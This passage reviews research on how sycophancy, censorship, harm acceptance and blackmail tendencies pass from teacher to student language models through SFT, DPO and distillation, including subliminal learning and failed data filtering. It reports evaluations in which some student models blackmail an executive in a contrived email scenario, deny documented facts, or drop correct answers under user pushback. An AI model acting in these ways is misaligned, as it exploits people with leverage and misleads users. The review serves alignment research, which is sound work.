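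Blank and colleagues provide the best evidence against this argument. They searched the about 260,000 examples in OLMo 3's preference data for users correcting the model on a fact. They found 11, and in those the user typically asked the model to add missing facts. Yet SFT on the chosen responses from this data raised the flip rate by 8.8 points, so capitulation can evidently increase without examples of it in the training data. The result doesn't settle the comparison, because the researchers didn't measure praise or show that the rise depended on the teacher.

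A student that copies its teacher's warmth may also become somewhat more likely to agree with users. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that fine-tuning for warmth increased wrong answers, and that the increase was about 3.4 percentage points larger when the user stated a belief. This is in tension with Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that praise and agreement have almost independent directions inside a model, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can alter several behaviours together. A student that seems to have copied only its teacher's friendly manner should therefore still be tested for stance agreement.

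A teacher swap could test the inference with two sets of prompts, one with almost no pushback and one in which users dispute a correct answer in, say, a tenth of conversations. If the inference is right, adding pushback should sharply raise the slope for capitulation and barely change the slope for praise. If capitulation passes to students just as strongly without pushback, they must be learning it from other features of the teacher's text.

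## Evidence from other traits that pass from teacher to student

Researchers have swapped teachers to study several traits other than sycophancy, including political censorship and willingness to accept harm to people. These experiments can show whether ordinary teacher responses pass on tendencies that nobody meant to teach, and whether removing the examples that visibly show a tendency prevents this. We can't infer from them how much sycophancy a student inherits.

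### Swapping Gemini's teachers

Much of the behaviour of Google's Gemini models seems to be in place by the end of SFT. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained two pretrained Gemini models with SFT and no later stages. These models scored much like the released versions on a range of safety tests. The team doesn't extend this claim to other model families, and one reader objected that the result may only show that Google's later safety training is weak.

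In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), the Google DeepMind team then looked for the part of SFT responsible. They paired 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data with four sets of responses: the original OLMo 3 set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and one set each from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash model on each set, so the four students differed only in which models had written their training responses.

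The tests covered three traits. Date confusion occurs when a model summarising documents from 2026 doubts that it is 2026. The blackmail test is a contrived scenario in which a model handling a company's email learns of an executive's affair and could use it as leverage. For negative emotion, the user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.

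Whether a student showed date confusion and blackmail depended on its teacher. Both appeared in the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses but not in the one trained on OLMo 3's, and the scores of the Kimi and GLM students also moved in the same direction as their teachers'. The students were less confused about the date than their teachers but more inclined to blackmail. Evidently, students can show a trait more strongly than their teachers on prompts unlike those in the training data, so a student could also score higher than its teacher on a sycophancy test.

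The result for negative emotion was different. It fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's own SFT prompts with OLMo 3's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference. They suspect that OLMo 3's prompts contain too little information about how to behave in such conversations, or that Gemini's SFT data includes frustrated responses to prompts missing from OLMo 3's. Of the three results, this is the most relevant to capitulation because the test consists of pushback. A teacher's ordinary responses may have little effect on how a student reacts when users object.

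### Replacing responses and dropping them

The same researchers picked out the prompts most likely to carry each trait. Using a judge model, they found 734 prompts for which Gemini's or OLMo 3's response mentioned a date, and 540 for which either response involved roleplay. They then changed only those prompts and retrained the student. The pattern below held for date confusion when they changed the date prompts and for blackmail when they changed the roleplay prompts.

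| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo 3's | Yes |
| OLMo 3's | Gemini's | No |
| Dropped | Gemini's | Yes |
| Dropped | OLMo 3's | No |

Gemini's responses to 5 to 7% of the prompts were enough to produce the trait, and replacing those responses removed it. But dropping the same prompts had almost no effect.

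The difference makes sense given what remains in the training data. Without the date prompts, the student's treatment of dates depends on what it learns from more than 9,000 other Gemini responses. Replacing Gemini's responses to the date prompts with OLMo 3's gives the student 734 examples of different behavior. Because replacement both removes the old teacher's examples and adds contrary ones, its success doesn't prove that the selected prompts were the trait's only source.

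The Gemini results show that a trait can come from the teacher's text and survive removing the responses that display it. So if a developer deletes every flattering response from a student's training data, retrains, and finds that the student flatters as much as before, the flattery may still have come from the teacher's text rather than from pretraining.

Blackmail was also easier to pass on than date confusion. When the researchers added Gemini's responses to OLMo 3's data at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while less of Gemini's text was enough to increase blackmail. Even Gemini's responses to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, fewer than 1% of the total, increased it. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that students that learn to roleplay also learn to blackmail. If they are right, a trait can pass to a student through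 a related habit, and a search for examples of the trait itself would not find how it was passed on.

### Transfer between model families

The Gemini experiments used a student from the same family as one of its teachers. One researcher later repeated the work with openly available models, each time using a teacher and student from different families. The teacher answered 20,000 prompts drawn in the same proportions as OLMo 3's SFT data, and the student trained on those answers.

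The clearest results concern political censorship. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, often denies documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model. The table gives the share of documented facts that each model actively denied across 90 questions.

| Model | False denials |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, the teacher | about 44% |
| Llama base model, no further training | about 1% |
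| Student after a filter removed China-related answers | about 35% |
| Student with 660 extra China-related prompts, answered by Qwen | 48% |
| Student with the same 660 prompts, answered by a more honest teacher | about 5% |

Only 4 of the 20,000 training examples touched on China, so the filter had almost nothing to remove. Yet the student denied facts nearly as often as its teacher. The rise from 1% to 35% compares a base model with an assistant, so some of it could come from learning to answer questions at all. The last two rows are better evidence because those students saw the same prompts. Changing the teacher on 660 of those prompts, about 3% of the training data, changed the denial rate by about 43 points.

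In the blackmail experiment, the teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every trial. A Qwen base model trained on its answers did so in 0 to 1% of trials, while the rate for Nemotron 3 Super, which had already been trained as a chatbot, rose from 4.7% to 25.8%. Nobody knows why only one of these students picked up the behaviour, though both engaged with the scenario. Deleting the 844 roleplay prompts left Nemotron's rate at 26.2%, while replacing their answers with those of a Qwen chatbot that rarely blackmails cut it to 8.7%. The pattern from Gemini held with another teacher and another student, although the replacement didn't return the rate to its original 4.7%.

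Unlike in the Gemini result, negative emotion did pass from teacher to student when Gemma 3 27B taught a Qwen base model. After a judge removed every training example with any detectable distress, the student's replies still averaged 0.68 out of 10 for distress, more than those of a student trained on Llama's answers. A stricter filter removed about twice as many examples but lowered the average only to 0.63. Gemma 3 is unusually prone to despair when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong, so the teachers may have differed more here than in the Gemini case. The effect was still small, and many of the student's distressed replies scored only 1 or 2.

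These results make it plausible that a response to pushback can pass between families through ordinary text. They don't show that this is usual.

### Correct answers that change later decisions

Tang and Yen's study of harm tested more strictly whether ordinary text can pass on a trait. Two versions of Qwen3-32B, one harm-accepting and one harm-avoiding, answered the same science questions, and students trained on their responses. Every training response reached a correct answer, and none contained a harmful request or a refusal. The evaluation put a model in charge of a task and made it choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The harm-accepting teacher chose to avoid harm in 24.9% of cases and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. Their students, based on Qwen2.5-7B, did so in 31.0% and 58.7% of cases, respectively.

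To find out what transmitted the difference, Tang and Yen looked for positions where the two teachers would have written different next tokens after the same text. These made up about 2% of positions and often fell at ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". They then retrained the students with those positions excluded from the loss, and ran a control that excluded the same number of other positions, chosen at random. The table shows how much the two teachers' students differed in harm avoidance.

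| Student | Full loss | Random positions left out | Differing positions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 points | 27.1 points | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 points | 26.1 points | 9.5 points |

A small part of the text therefore accounted for much of the effect, and a reader would have had no reason to flag it. But much of the gap remained, especially for Qwen2.5-7B.

Paraphrasing didn't remove the gap either. Tang and Yen had three other models rewrite the responses, and the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained the more cautious one in every combination of rewriter and student. But the choice of rewriter also affected harm avoidance. The Qwen2.5-7B student trained on the unmodified teacher's responses scored 14.5 points below the untrained model on harm avoidance when Ministral-8B did the rewriting, and 18.6 points above it when Granite did. A model that edits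 training data is in effect another teacher, so anyone tracing a student's sycophancy needs to know which models edited the text as well as which one wrote it.

After later DPO training on general safety data, the gap between students of the original and harm-accepting teachers shrank from about 15 to 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 17 to 7 for Granite. Preference training can therefore change a student's behaviour substantially without fully erasing what it inherited.

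When Tang and Yen built their teachers from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, transfer was weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed. The teacher also had no consistent effect on how students handled openly harmful requests, even though this behaviour seems closely related to the one that did transfer. A student could likewise inherit its teacher's tendency to praise but not its tendency to capitulate.

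### When the student writes its own answers

Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation, in which students wrote their own answers to 6,943 knowledge questions. The students still diverged depending on which teacher they had.

| Teacher scoring the answers | Harm avoidance, Qwen2.5-7B | Harm avoidance, Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 28.4% | 33.4% |
| Original | 35.5% | 39.5% |
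| Harm-avoiding | 35.8% | 42.5% |

The gaps of 7.4 and 9.1 points correspond to inheritance slopes of 0.24 and 0.29, well below the 0.88 and 0.75 measured for the same pairs with teacher-written text. The training questions and other settings also differed, so the change of method may not explain the whole drop.

The loss function gives one reason to expect weaker transfer. Tang and Yen used reverse KL, which measures the mismatch between student and teacher by weighting each possible token by the student's probability. Forward KL weights it by the teacher's, and SFT on teacher-written text amounts to an estimate of forward KL. Let s be the student's probability for some token and t the teacher's. From the gradients in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, the upward push on the student's raw score for that token is

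forward KL: t − s

reverse KL: s · [D − ln(s / t)]

where D is the total reverse KL at that position. Suppose a user objects to a correct answer, and the teacher starts its reply with "You're" (as in "You're right") 60% of the time. If we treat every other opening as a single alternative, the push towards "You're" is as follows.

| Student's starting probability | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
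|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Reverse KL hardly pushes the student towards a behavior it almost never shows, but it does little to stop the student from copying a behavior it already shows fairly often. This fits the earlier experiment with a Spanish-speaking teacher, where only on-policy training with reverse KL kept students answering in English. Forward and reverse KL are both lowest when student and teacher agree, so reverse KL may delay copying more than it prevents it.

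A developer therefore can't assume that on-policy distillation blocks inheritance. It may not even slow inheritance much in a student that already capitulates often. Nobody has yet tested this for any of the three sycophantic behaviours.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

One possible reason a trait survives the removal of every visible example is that mild traces remain. A filter may catch "this is a masterpiece" but miss "what a thoughtful question", and a student might generalise from the weaker phrase to the stronger one.

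Another possible explanation is that the student infers a whole persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If a student has learned that eager, deferential assistants also tend to flatter, training it on eager answers to coding questions might be enough to bring out the flattery. The three researchers are unsure how complete the persona selection model is.

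The third possibility is subliminal learning, in which the student acquires the trait from statistical patterns in the text that are unrelated to the trait's meaning. The three explanations predict different results.

| Experiment | Mild traces | Whole persona | Subliminal learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the filter | Trait shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| Train only on unrelated topics | Trait weak or absent | Trait appears if the text still suits the character | Trait appears |
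| Use a student with different starting weights | Trait still passes | Trait still passes if the student knows the character | Trait mostly fails to pass |

The filter results count against the simplest version of the mild-traces explanation. In the replication, almost all the extra examples that the stricter distress filter removed were borderline, and removing them barely helped. But the traces may belong to a related trait that nobody filtered for. For example, early follow-up work suggests that general political content may have passed the censorship to the student.

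Rosser and Lee (2026) tested filters much more widely in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*. They fine-tuned a mid-trained OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 of its SFT examples and studied seven resulting behaviours. For each behaviour, they used several methods to find the examples most responsible for it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. Only refusal fell much more than it did when they removed examples at random. In a control with planted bad financial advice, however, a judge model found 97% of the planted examples, and removing what it flagged eliminated the misbehaviour they had caused.

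Telling users that their feelings are valid was the closest of the seven behaviours to flattery, although it is more like sympathy than praise. Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained such a phrase, yet removing the 10% of examples most likely to encourage it didn't make the model say it any less. Training on coding problems alone also produced the behaviour, but less strongly.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviours came from assistant characters already in the model's mid-training data, which supports the persona explanation. Validation of feelings fits this explanation less well. When they cut off a response just before this behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue, the results suggested that SFT had taught it. Their experiments also used only one set of teachers, so they show that filtering fails but not that the teacher was responsible.

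If the student does adopt a persona, it is probably not as simple as "behave like Gemini". Google DeepMind's researchers point out that the three traits they studied would have changed together if it were, and they didn't. In the open replication, removing every response that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but the student remained just as prone to distress.

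### Why subliminal learning usually needs shared weights

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit a strict numerical format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. The effect also appeared when the training data was code or worked solutions to maths problems.

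The transfer generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because both were trained from the same checkpoint. The later journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, extends the condition from a shared base model to base models that behave alike.

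A theorem from Cloud and colleagues helps explain the condition. They prove that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, provided that both started from the same weights. A simplified version with squared error gives the idea. Let the teacher's weights be the shared starting weights plus a small change Δ, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by η · JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between that change and the teacher's is

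Δ · (η · JᵀJΔ) = η · |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the prompt was about, the student moves in the teacher's direction or not at all. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and its output differs from the teacher's for many reasons besides Δ, so the guarantee is gone.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction such as "You love cats" works largely like adding one direction to the model's activations, and that training a student on the resulting numbers builds a similar direction into it. Different models represent the same concept along different directions, which would explain why the effect seldom crosses between them. When an animal's direction didn't change the original model's preferences, students didn't pick up a preference for that animal either. The effect appeared only when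 the researchers trained a small add-on to the weights, a common way to save memory, and not when they trained all the weights.

The rule about shared weights has exceptions. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) detected transfer across model families, though it was noisier, after subtracting the effect of similar data from a teacher without the trait. They also found that more data made transfer more specific. The teacher's preferred animal stood out above every other animal in the student for only 2 of 16 preferences with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports transfer across models, though it is much weaker than within one model.

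Subliminal learning is therefore a poor explanation for most of the results above. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights, and the censorship experiment paired Qwen with Llama. Subliminal learning is more plausible when a developer fine-tunes a base model on text from a chatbot built on that same base. The GPT-2 experiment described earlier, in which lists of numbers seemed to pass on sycophancy, used such a pair, so it is weak evidence about a Llama student with a Qwen teacher.

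### How far the analogy reaches

Sycophancy depends on the user, unlike most of the traits above. Qwen3.5-9B denies facts about Tiananmen no matter who asks, so its student can learn to deny them too. Stance agreement requires the answer to change with the user's opinion. A student could therefore copy a teacher's false claims without learning deference, or learn deference from a teacher whose claims were mostly true. The harm experiment is a closer parallel because its students learned a way of weighing two considerations and applied it to situations they hadn't seen in training.

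In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) studied whether students inherit behaviours with narrow triggers. Some of their teachers had extra knowledge of a benchmark, and others refused any request that contained a particular trigger. Students trained on the teacher's text acquired the benchmark knowledge but almost none of the triggered refusals. Training on the teacher's token probabilities passed on considerably more of the refusals. They conclude that sampled text transmits broad properties better than behaviours tied to a rare condition. Most of their results come from single training runs in two model families.

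Praise looks like one of the broad properties, so a filter that catches the worst examples would probably leave much of the style in the data. Stance agreement is harder to classify, but its trigger isn't rare, because users often state opinions.

Capitulation looks more like triggered refusal, because most training prompts contain no objection. But Mansurov and colleagues trained their teachers to behave normally whenever the trigger was absent, whereas a model that caves in to users may also be more apologetic or less assertive in ordinary replies. A student could pick up those habits and cave in as a result, much as Gemini's students may have learned to blackmail by learning to roleplay. Blackmail also depends on a situation that ordinary training data rarely contains, yet it passed to some students. Blank and colleagues found that capitulation can also pass through neutral preference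 data, though they used DPO.

Whether capitulation passes through SFT probably depends on how much a teacher's readiness to give in also shows in its ordinary answers. An experimenter could test this by comparing students of a teacher that praises lavishly but rarely abandons a correct answer with students of a teacher that does neither. If the first teacher's students start to both flatter and capitulate, the persona explanation gains support. If they only flatter, the two behaviours can pass separately, and a teacher's score for praise would not predict how its students handle pushback.

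## Tracing sycophancy through teacher-written preference data

The best-documented case of a student model learning to capitulate from its teacher through ordinary text involves preference pairs in which a strong model wrote every chosen response and a weak model wrote every rejected one.

### Delta learning

The method is called delta learning. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can improve by training on pairs in which both responses are worse than its own, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one. They first tried this on a small Llama chatbot, using the number of bold headings in a response because it is easy to count.

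| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in the training text. DPO moved that number in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, far past anything in the training data, until nearly every word was a heading.

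The same idea works for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0, although much larger models wrote those responses and GPT-4o judged them, at a cost of about $10,000. OLMo 3's developers used delta learning for roughly half of their preference data, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B writing the rejected ones.

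Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, that response pairs from two fixed models consistently improved students less than pairs from many models ranked by a judge. They attribute this to differences between the two models that are unrelated to quality. In their data, Qwen3-32B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 81% of pairs. For another pair of models, a classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text, perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers to maths problems. A student can lower its loss by learning any such difference, which could include a readiness to give in to users.

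### What DPO learns from two fixed writers

The DPO loss for one pair, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define it, is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

r(y) = τ · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the student, π₀ is the frozen copy of its starting point, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The implicit reward r is positive when training has made a response more probable and negative when training has made it less probable. The constant τ (β in the paper) controls how strongly the loss resists movement away from the frozen copy, so it is the inverse of the optimisation strength in the RLHF formula. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with bigger steps for pairs that the student currently ranks the wrong way round.

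Now suppose that model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. Given two responses a and b to the same prompt, without their labels, the odds that a is the chosen one are

C(a) · R(b) / (C(b) · R(a))

where C(a) is the probability that C would write a, and so on. The loss is lowest when the difference between the student's two rewards equals the logarithm of these odds. That requires r(y) to equal ln(C(y) / R(y)), give or take a constant for each prompt, and so

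π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · (C(y | x) / R(y | x))^(1/τ)

This formula has no term for quality. If both writers are equally likely to produce a response, the ratio is 1 and training doesn't make the student more or less likely to produce it. If C produces it more often than R, the student learns to produce it more often, even if C rarely does.

Suppose that, on some prompt, the starting model overpraises the user 20% of the time, C does so 30% of the time and R 10%. SFT on C's responses would move the student towards 30%. DPO with τ = 1 multiplies the student's odds of overpraising by the ratio of C's odds to R's, about 3.9, which raises its rate to 49%, higher than either teacher's. If R had also overpraised 30% of the time, DPO would have left the student at 20%. Real training stops well short of this ideal solution, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

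### Swapping the writers in OLMo 3's data

Blank and colleagues tested whether this explains why OLMo 3's flip rate more than doubled during DPO. They started from the SFT checkpoint, which flipped on 12.5% of questions, and trained one student on the Qwen3 pairs alone. They trained another on the same pairs with the labels reversed, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones.

The student with the original labels flipped on 35% of questions according to the paper's main text, or 38.1% according to its appendix. The student with reversed labels flipped on 0.6%. The only change was which writer counted as better, so the contrast between the two writers must have caused the difference.

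Despite its low flip rate, the reversed student still gave in 81.7% of the time when the user named a particular wrong option, compared with 97.5% for the SFT checkpoint. It scored 39.3% on MMLU, against 57.7% for the student with the original labels, partly because a fifth of its answers contained no readable letter. Unreadable replies don't explain the low flip rate, since almost all of its replies to pushback were readable.

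Blank and colleagues then looked for a general rule. They had nine models from three families (four sizes of Qwen3, three of Llama 3 and two of OLMo 2) answer the same prompts, and trained 15 new students on different pairings of these writers, always within a family. As a predictor they used the log-ratio of the two teachers' flip rates,

ln(flip rate of the chosen writer / flip rate of the rejected writer)

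Qwen3-32B flips 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the log-ratio is ln(22.5), or about 3.1, for OLMo 3's original pair and about −3.1 if the labels are reversed.

Across the pairs, the log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' flip rates. In the published figures, each additional unit of log-ratio was associated with a flip rate about 6 points higher. The original student flipped nearly three times as often as Qwen3-32B, the more sycophantic of its two teachers. An evaluator who compared only the flip rates of teacher and student would therefore probably conclude that most of the student's capitulation did not come from its teachers.

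### From response probabilities to flip rates

Blank and colleagues motivate the log-ratio with the DPO formula. The reward that best explains the labels is ln(C(y) / R(y)), which they approximate by the logarithm of the ratio of flip rates. This approximation is plausible, but they do not derive it.

Even if the prompts contained pushback, the formula would compare giving in with holding firm, so the natural measure would be the difference between the teachers' log-odds of giving in, rather than the log-ratio of their flip rates. The choice hardly matters for the original Qwen3 pair, since their log-odds differ by 3.3. With flip rates of 44.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 24.2% for Llama-3.2-1B, the log-ratio is 0.62 and the difference in log-odds is 0.94.

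A more serious problem is that the training data contains almost no examples of users objecting to an answer. The loss determines the student's rewards only for responses to the prompts in the data, so the student has to extrapolate when a user objects. The mathematics doesn't require this extrapolation to follow the difference between its teachers' flip rates. The log-ratio is therefore an informed guess, and the evidence for it comes from the regression.

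Other guesses are just as natural. Curci and colleagues prove that when two fixed writers produce all the pairs, somebody who could see only whether a response had a given trait would pick out the chosen response with probability

½ + ½ · |p_C − p_R|

where p_C and p_R are the rates at which the two writers show the trait. Here the plain difference matters. If every prompt contained pushback, capitulation would identify the chosen response 56.5% of the time for the original Qwen3 pair and 60% of the time for the Llama pair. Yet the Llama pair produced a student that flipped on only 22.2% of questions. Over all 16 pairs in the published tables, the difference in flip rates accounts for about 29% of the variation among students and the log-ratio for about 77%.

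The log-ratio's apparent advantage depends heavily on one model, Qwen3-0.6B, which appears in six of the 16 pairs. This model almost never flips, so any pair that includes it has an extreme ratio. In the other ten pairs, the log-ratio accounts for only about 18% of the variation.

The ratio also depends on how the user objects. When the user names a wrong option, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B give in about equally often, so the log-ratio is close to zero. Under the rule, reversing the labels should then make almost no difference, but it made a difference of 17 points. The rule does even worse for the student trained to prefer Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-4B. Those teachers differ by 1.4 points on this kind of pushback, but the student fell from 97.5% to 44.3%.

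### Another student, other losses and judged pairs

The result doesn't depend on OLMo 3's starting checkpoint. Tülu 3's flip rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO on its own judged preference data. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but used Qwen3-32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint reached 27.0% when trained on these pairs, and 28.6% when trained on OLMo 3's whole preference set.

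The increase again appeared only when the user objected without naming another answer. When the user named a wrong option, the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint gave in 71.4% of the time and the retrained student 59.7%. So training on the Qwen3 pairs made the model more likely to drop its own answer but less likely to adopt the user's.

The effect is not specific to DPO either. Blank and colleagues trained the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint on the full preference set with six other losses that contrast good and bad responses. The last column gives the share of replies to pushback, across all 17 wordings, that contained no readable answer.

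| Training method | Flip rate | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| DPO (official checkpoint) | 31.6% | 6.1% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 10.7% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 13.9% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7.4% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 48.9% |

The result for APO-Down means little because about half of its replies were unreadable. ORPO's result is the most reliable of the high figures, but its learning rate was eight times DPO's, so the table can't show that ORPO is inherently worse. SFT's learning rate was five times DPO's, so its smaller effect is probably not due to gentler training. Training the student to avoid the rejected responses seems to add considerable capitulation beyond what it learns by imitating the chosen ones.

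Pairs from many writers had a smaller effect. A student flipped on 21.1% of questions when trained only on the part of OLMo 3's data that GPT-4.1 had judged, compared with 38.1% for the Qwen3 part. This comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two parts may differ in their prompts as well as their writers. The Tülu 3 experiment held the prompts fixed, and the rates were 7.0% with judged pairs and 27.0% with Qwen3 pairs.

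Curci and colleagues' analysis suggests why. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, all the pairs favor the same side of every trait on which the two models differ. In a large pool, a model may write the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another, so many of these differences cancel, but a difference remains if the trait correlates with response quality. Blank and colleagues suspect that this explains the remaining rise, since larger models tend to write better responses and, in their measurements, to flip more. When they averaged the flip rates of the models in the pool, weighted by how often each one wrote a chosen or a rejected response, the student fell close to the line from the single pairs.

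A judge can also pass on its own preferences. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), students trained on a biased judge's choices came to favour the judge's preferred animal, and swapping the labels made them favour it less. Nobody has tested whether GPT-4.1's choices had a similar effect on sycophancy in OLMo 3.

### The search for responsible examples

If the data taught OLMo 3 to capitulate, it probably didn't do so through direct examples. Only about 10,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs contain more than one turn. In the 11 where Blank and colleagues found a user correcting the model on a fact, both responses did what the user asked, and the chosen one was just better written.

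More subtly, the chosen responses may agree with users more often in general. This would be the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe, in which rewarding agreement teaches the student to agree. To check, Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read every pair, without labels showing which response was chosen, and score from 0 to 1 how far each response endorsed the user's stance.

| User's stance | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
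|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5,650 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Can't be verified | 5,616 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| False | 8,788 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Over the whole dataset, the chosen responses agreed very slightly less than the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, the endorsing response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. By this measure, the pairs favour sycophancy less than human preference data does, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred response tends to be the more validating one. The pairs therefore can't have raised OLMo 3's flip rate by rewarding agreement with false claims. They do reward agreeing with users who are right, and a student might overgeneralise from that, but more pairs reward correcting users who are wrong, and the two responses differ more in those pairs.

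Perhaps the signal is in examples that neither a reader nor a judge model would identify. Blank and colleagues looked for such examples with probe-based data attribution. They averaged OLMo 3's activations on the test conversations before and after DPO, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction in which DPO had changed the model. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one. They suspected the pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction as the overall change of carrying the signal.

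Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports success with this method on another side effect of DPO, in which OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. According to Blank and colleagues, removing the top 30,000 examples reduced that behaviour by 63%. When they removed up to 60,000 examples for capitulation, it did not decrease.

They also tried the reverse, looking for a subset that makes students especially sycophantic. They used logit-linear selection, a technique introduced in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. It measures, for each pair, how much a system prompt describing the unwanted behaviour raises a model's probability of producing the chosen response compared with the rejected one. Here, the prompt described a model that yields to social pressure. Students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen3 pairs flipped at most 3 points more often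 than students trained on 25,000 random ones, and no more often under OLMo 3's own training settings.

The technique does work on other data. When Blank and colleagues applied it to Tulu 2.5, an older collection of preference data, the selected pairs made students more sycophantic. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports the same for several student models trained on 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in that collection. Still, Blank and colleagues scored only the first 20 tokens of each response, so they could have missed a later signal.

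They conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. They also trained students on random samples of the Qwen3 pairs, and the effect of dataset size fits this conclusion.

| Qwen3 pairs used | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| About 125,000 (all) | 38.1% |

The better the student had learned to rank the chosen responses above the rejected ones, the higher its flip rate tended to be. A larger sample also means more training steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of more data from those of more training.

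These figures make the failure of filtering less surprising. Removing 60,000 pairs at random from the full dataset would leave around 96,000 Qwen3 pairs, enough to produce a flip rate above 30%. Filtering could have succeeded only if the signal had been concentrated in the pairs it removed. Blank and colleagues also infer that a developer could delete over 70% of the dataset without affecting sycophancy, but this is true only if the remaining 75,000 pairs are Qwen3 pairs, since the judged pairs have a weaker effect.

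Rosser and Lee also found that filtering SFT data mostly failed. So a developer who filters teacher-written data and finds nothing suspicious learns little about whether a student will pick up its teachers' habits.

### Capability as a rival explanation

Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides their readiness to give in. The student may be learning a behavior that comes with general capability, such as paying close attention to the user's latest message, and dropping correct answers may be a side effect. Several of the test's objections are also instructions, such as "That's wrong! Try again." A model that reliably follows instructions will try again, while a weak model may repeat its first answer. If so, Qwen3-0.6B's flip rate of 0.6% reflects poor instruction following rather than firmness.

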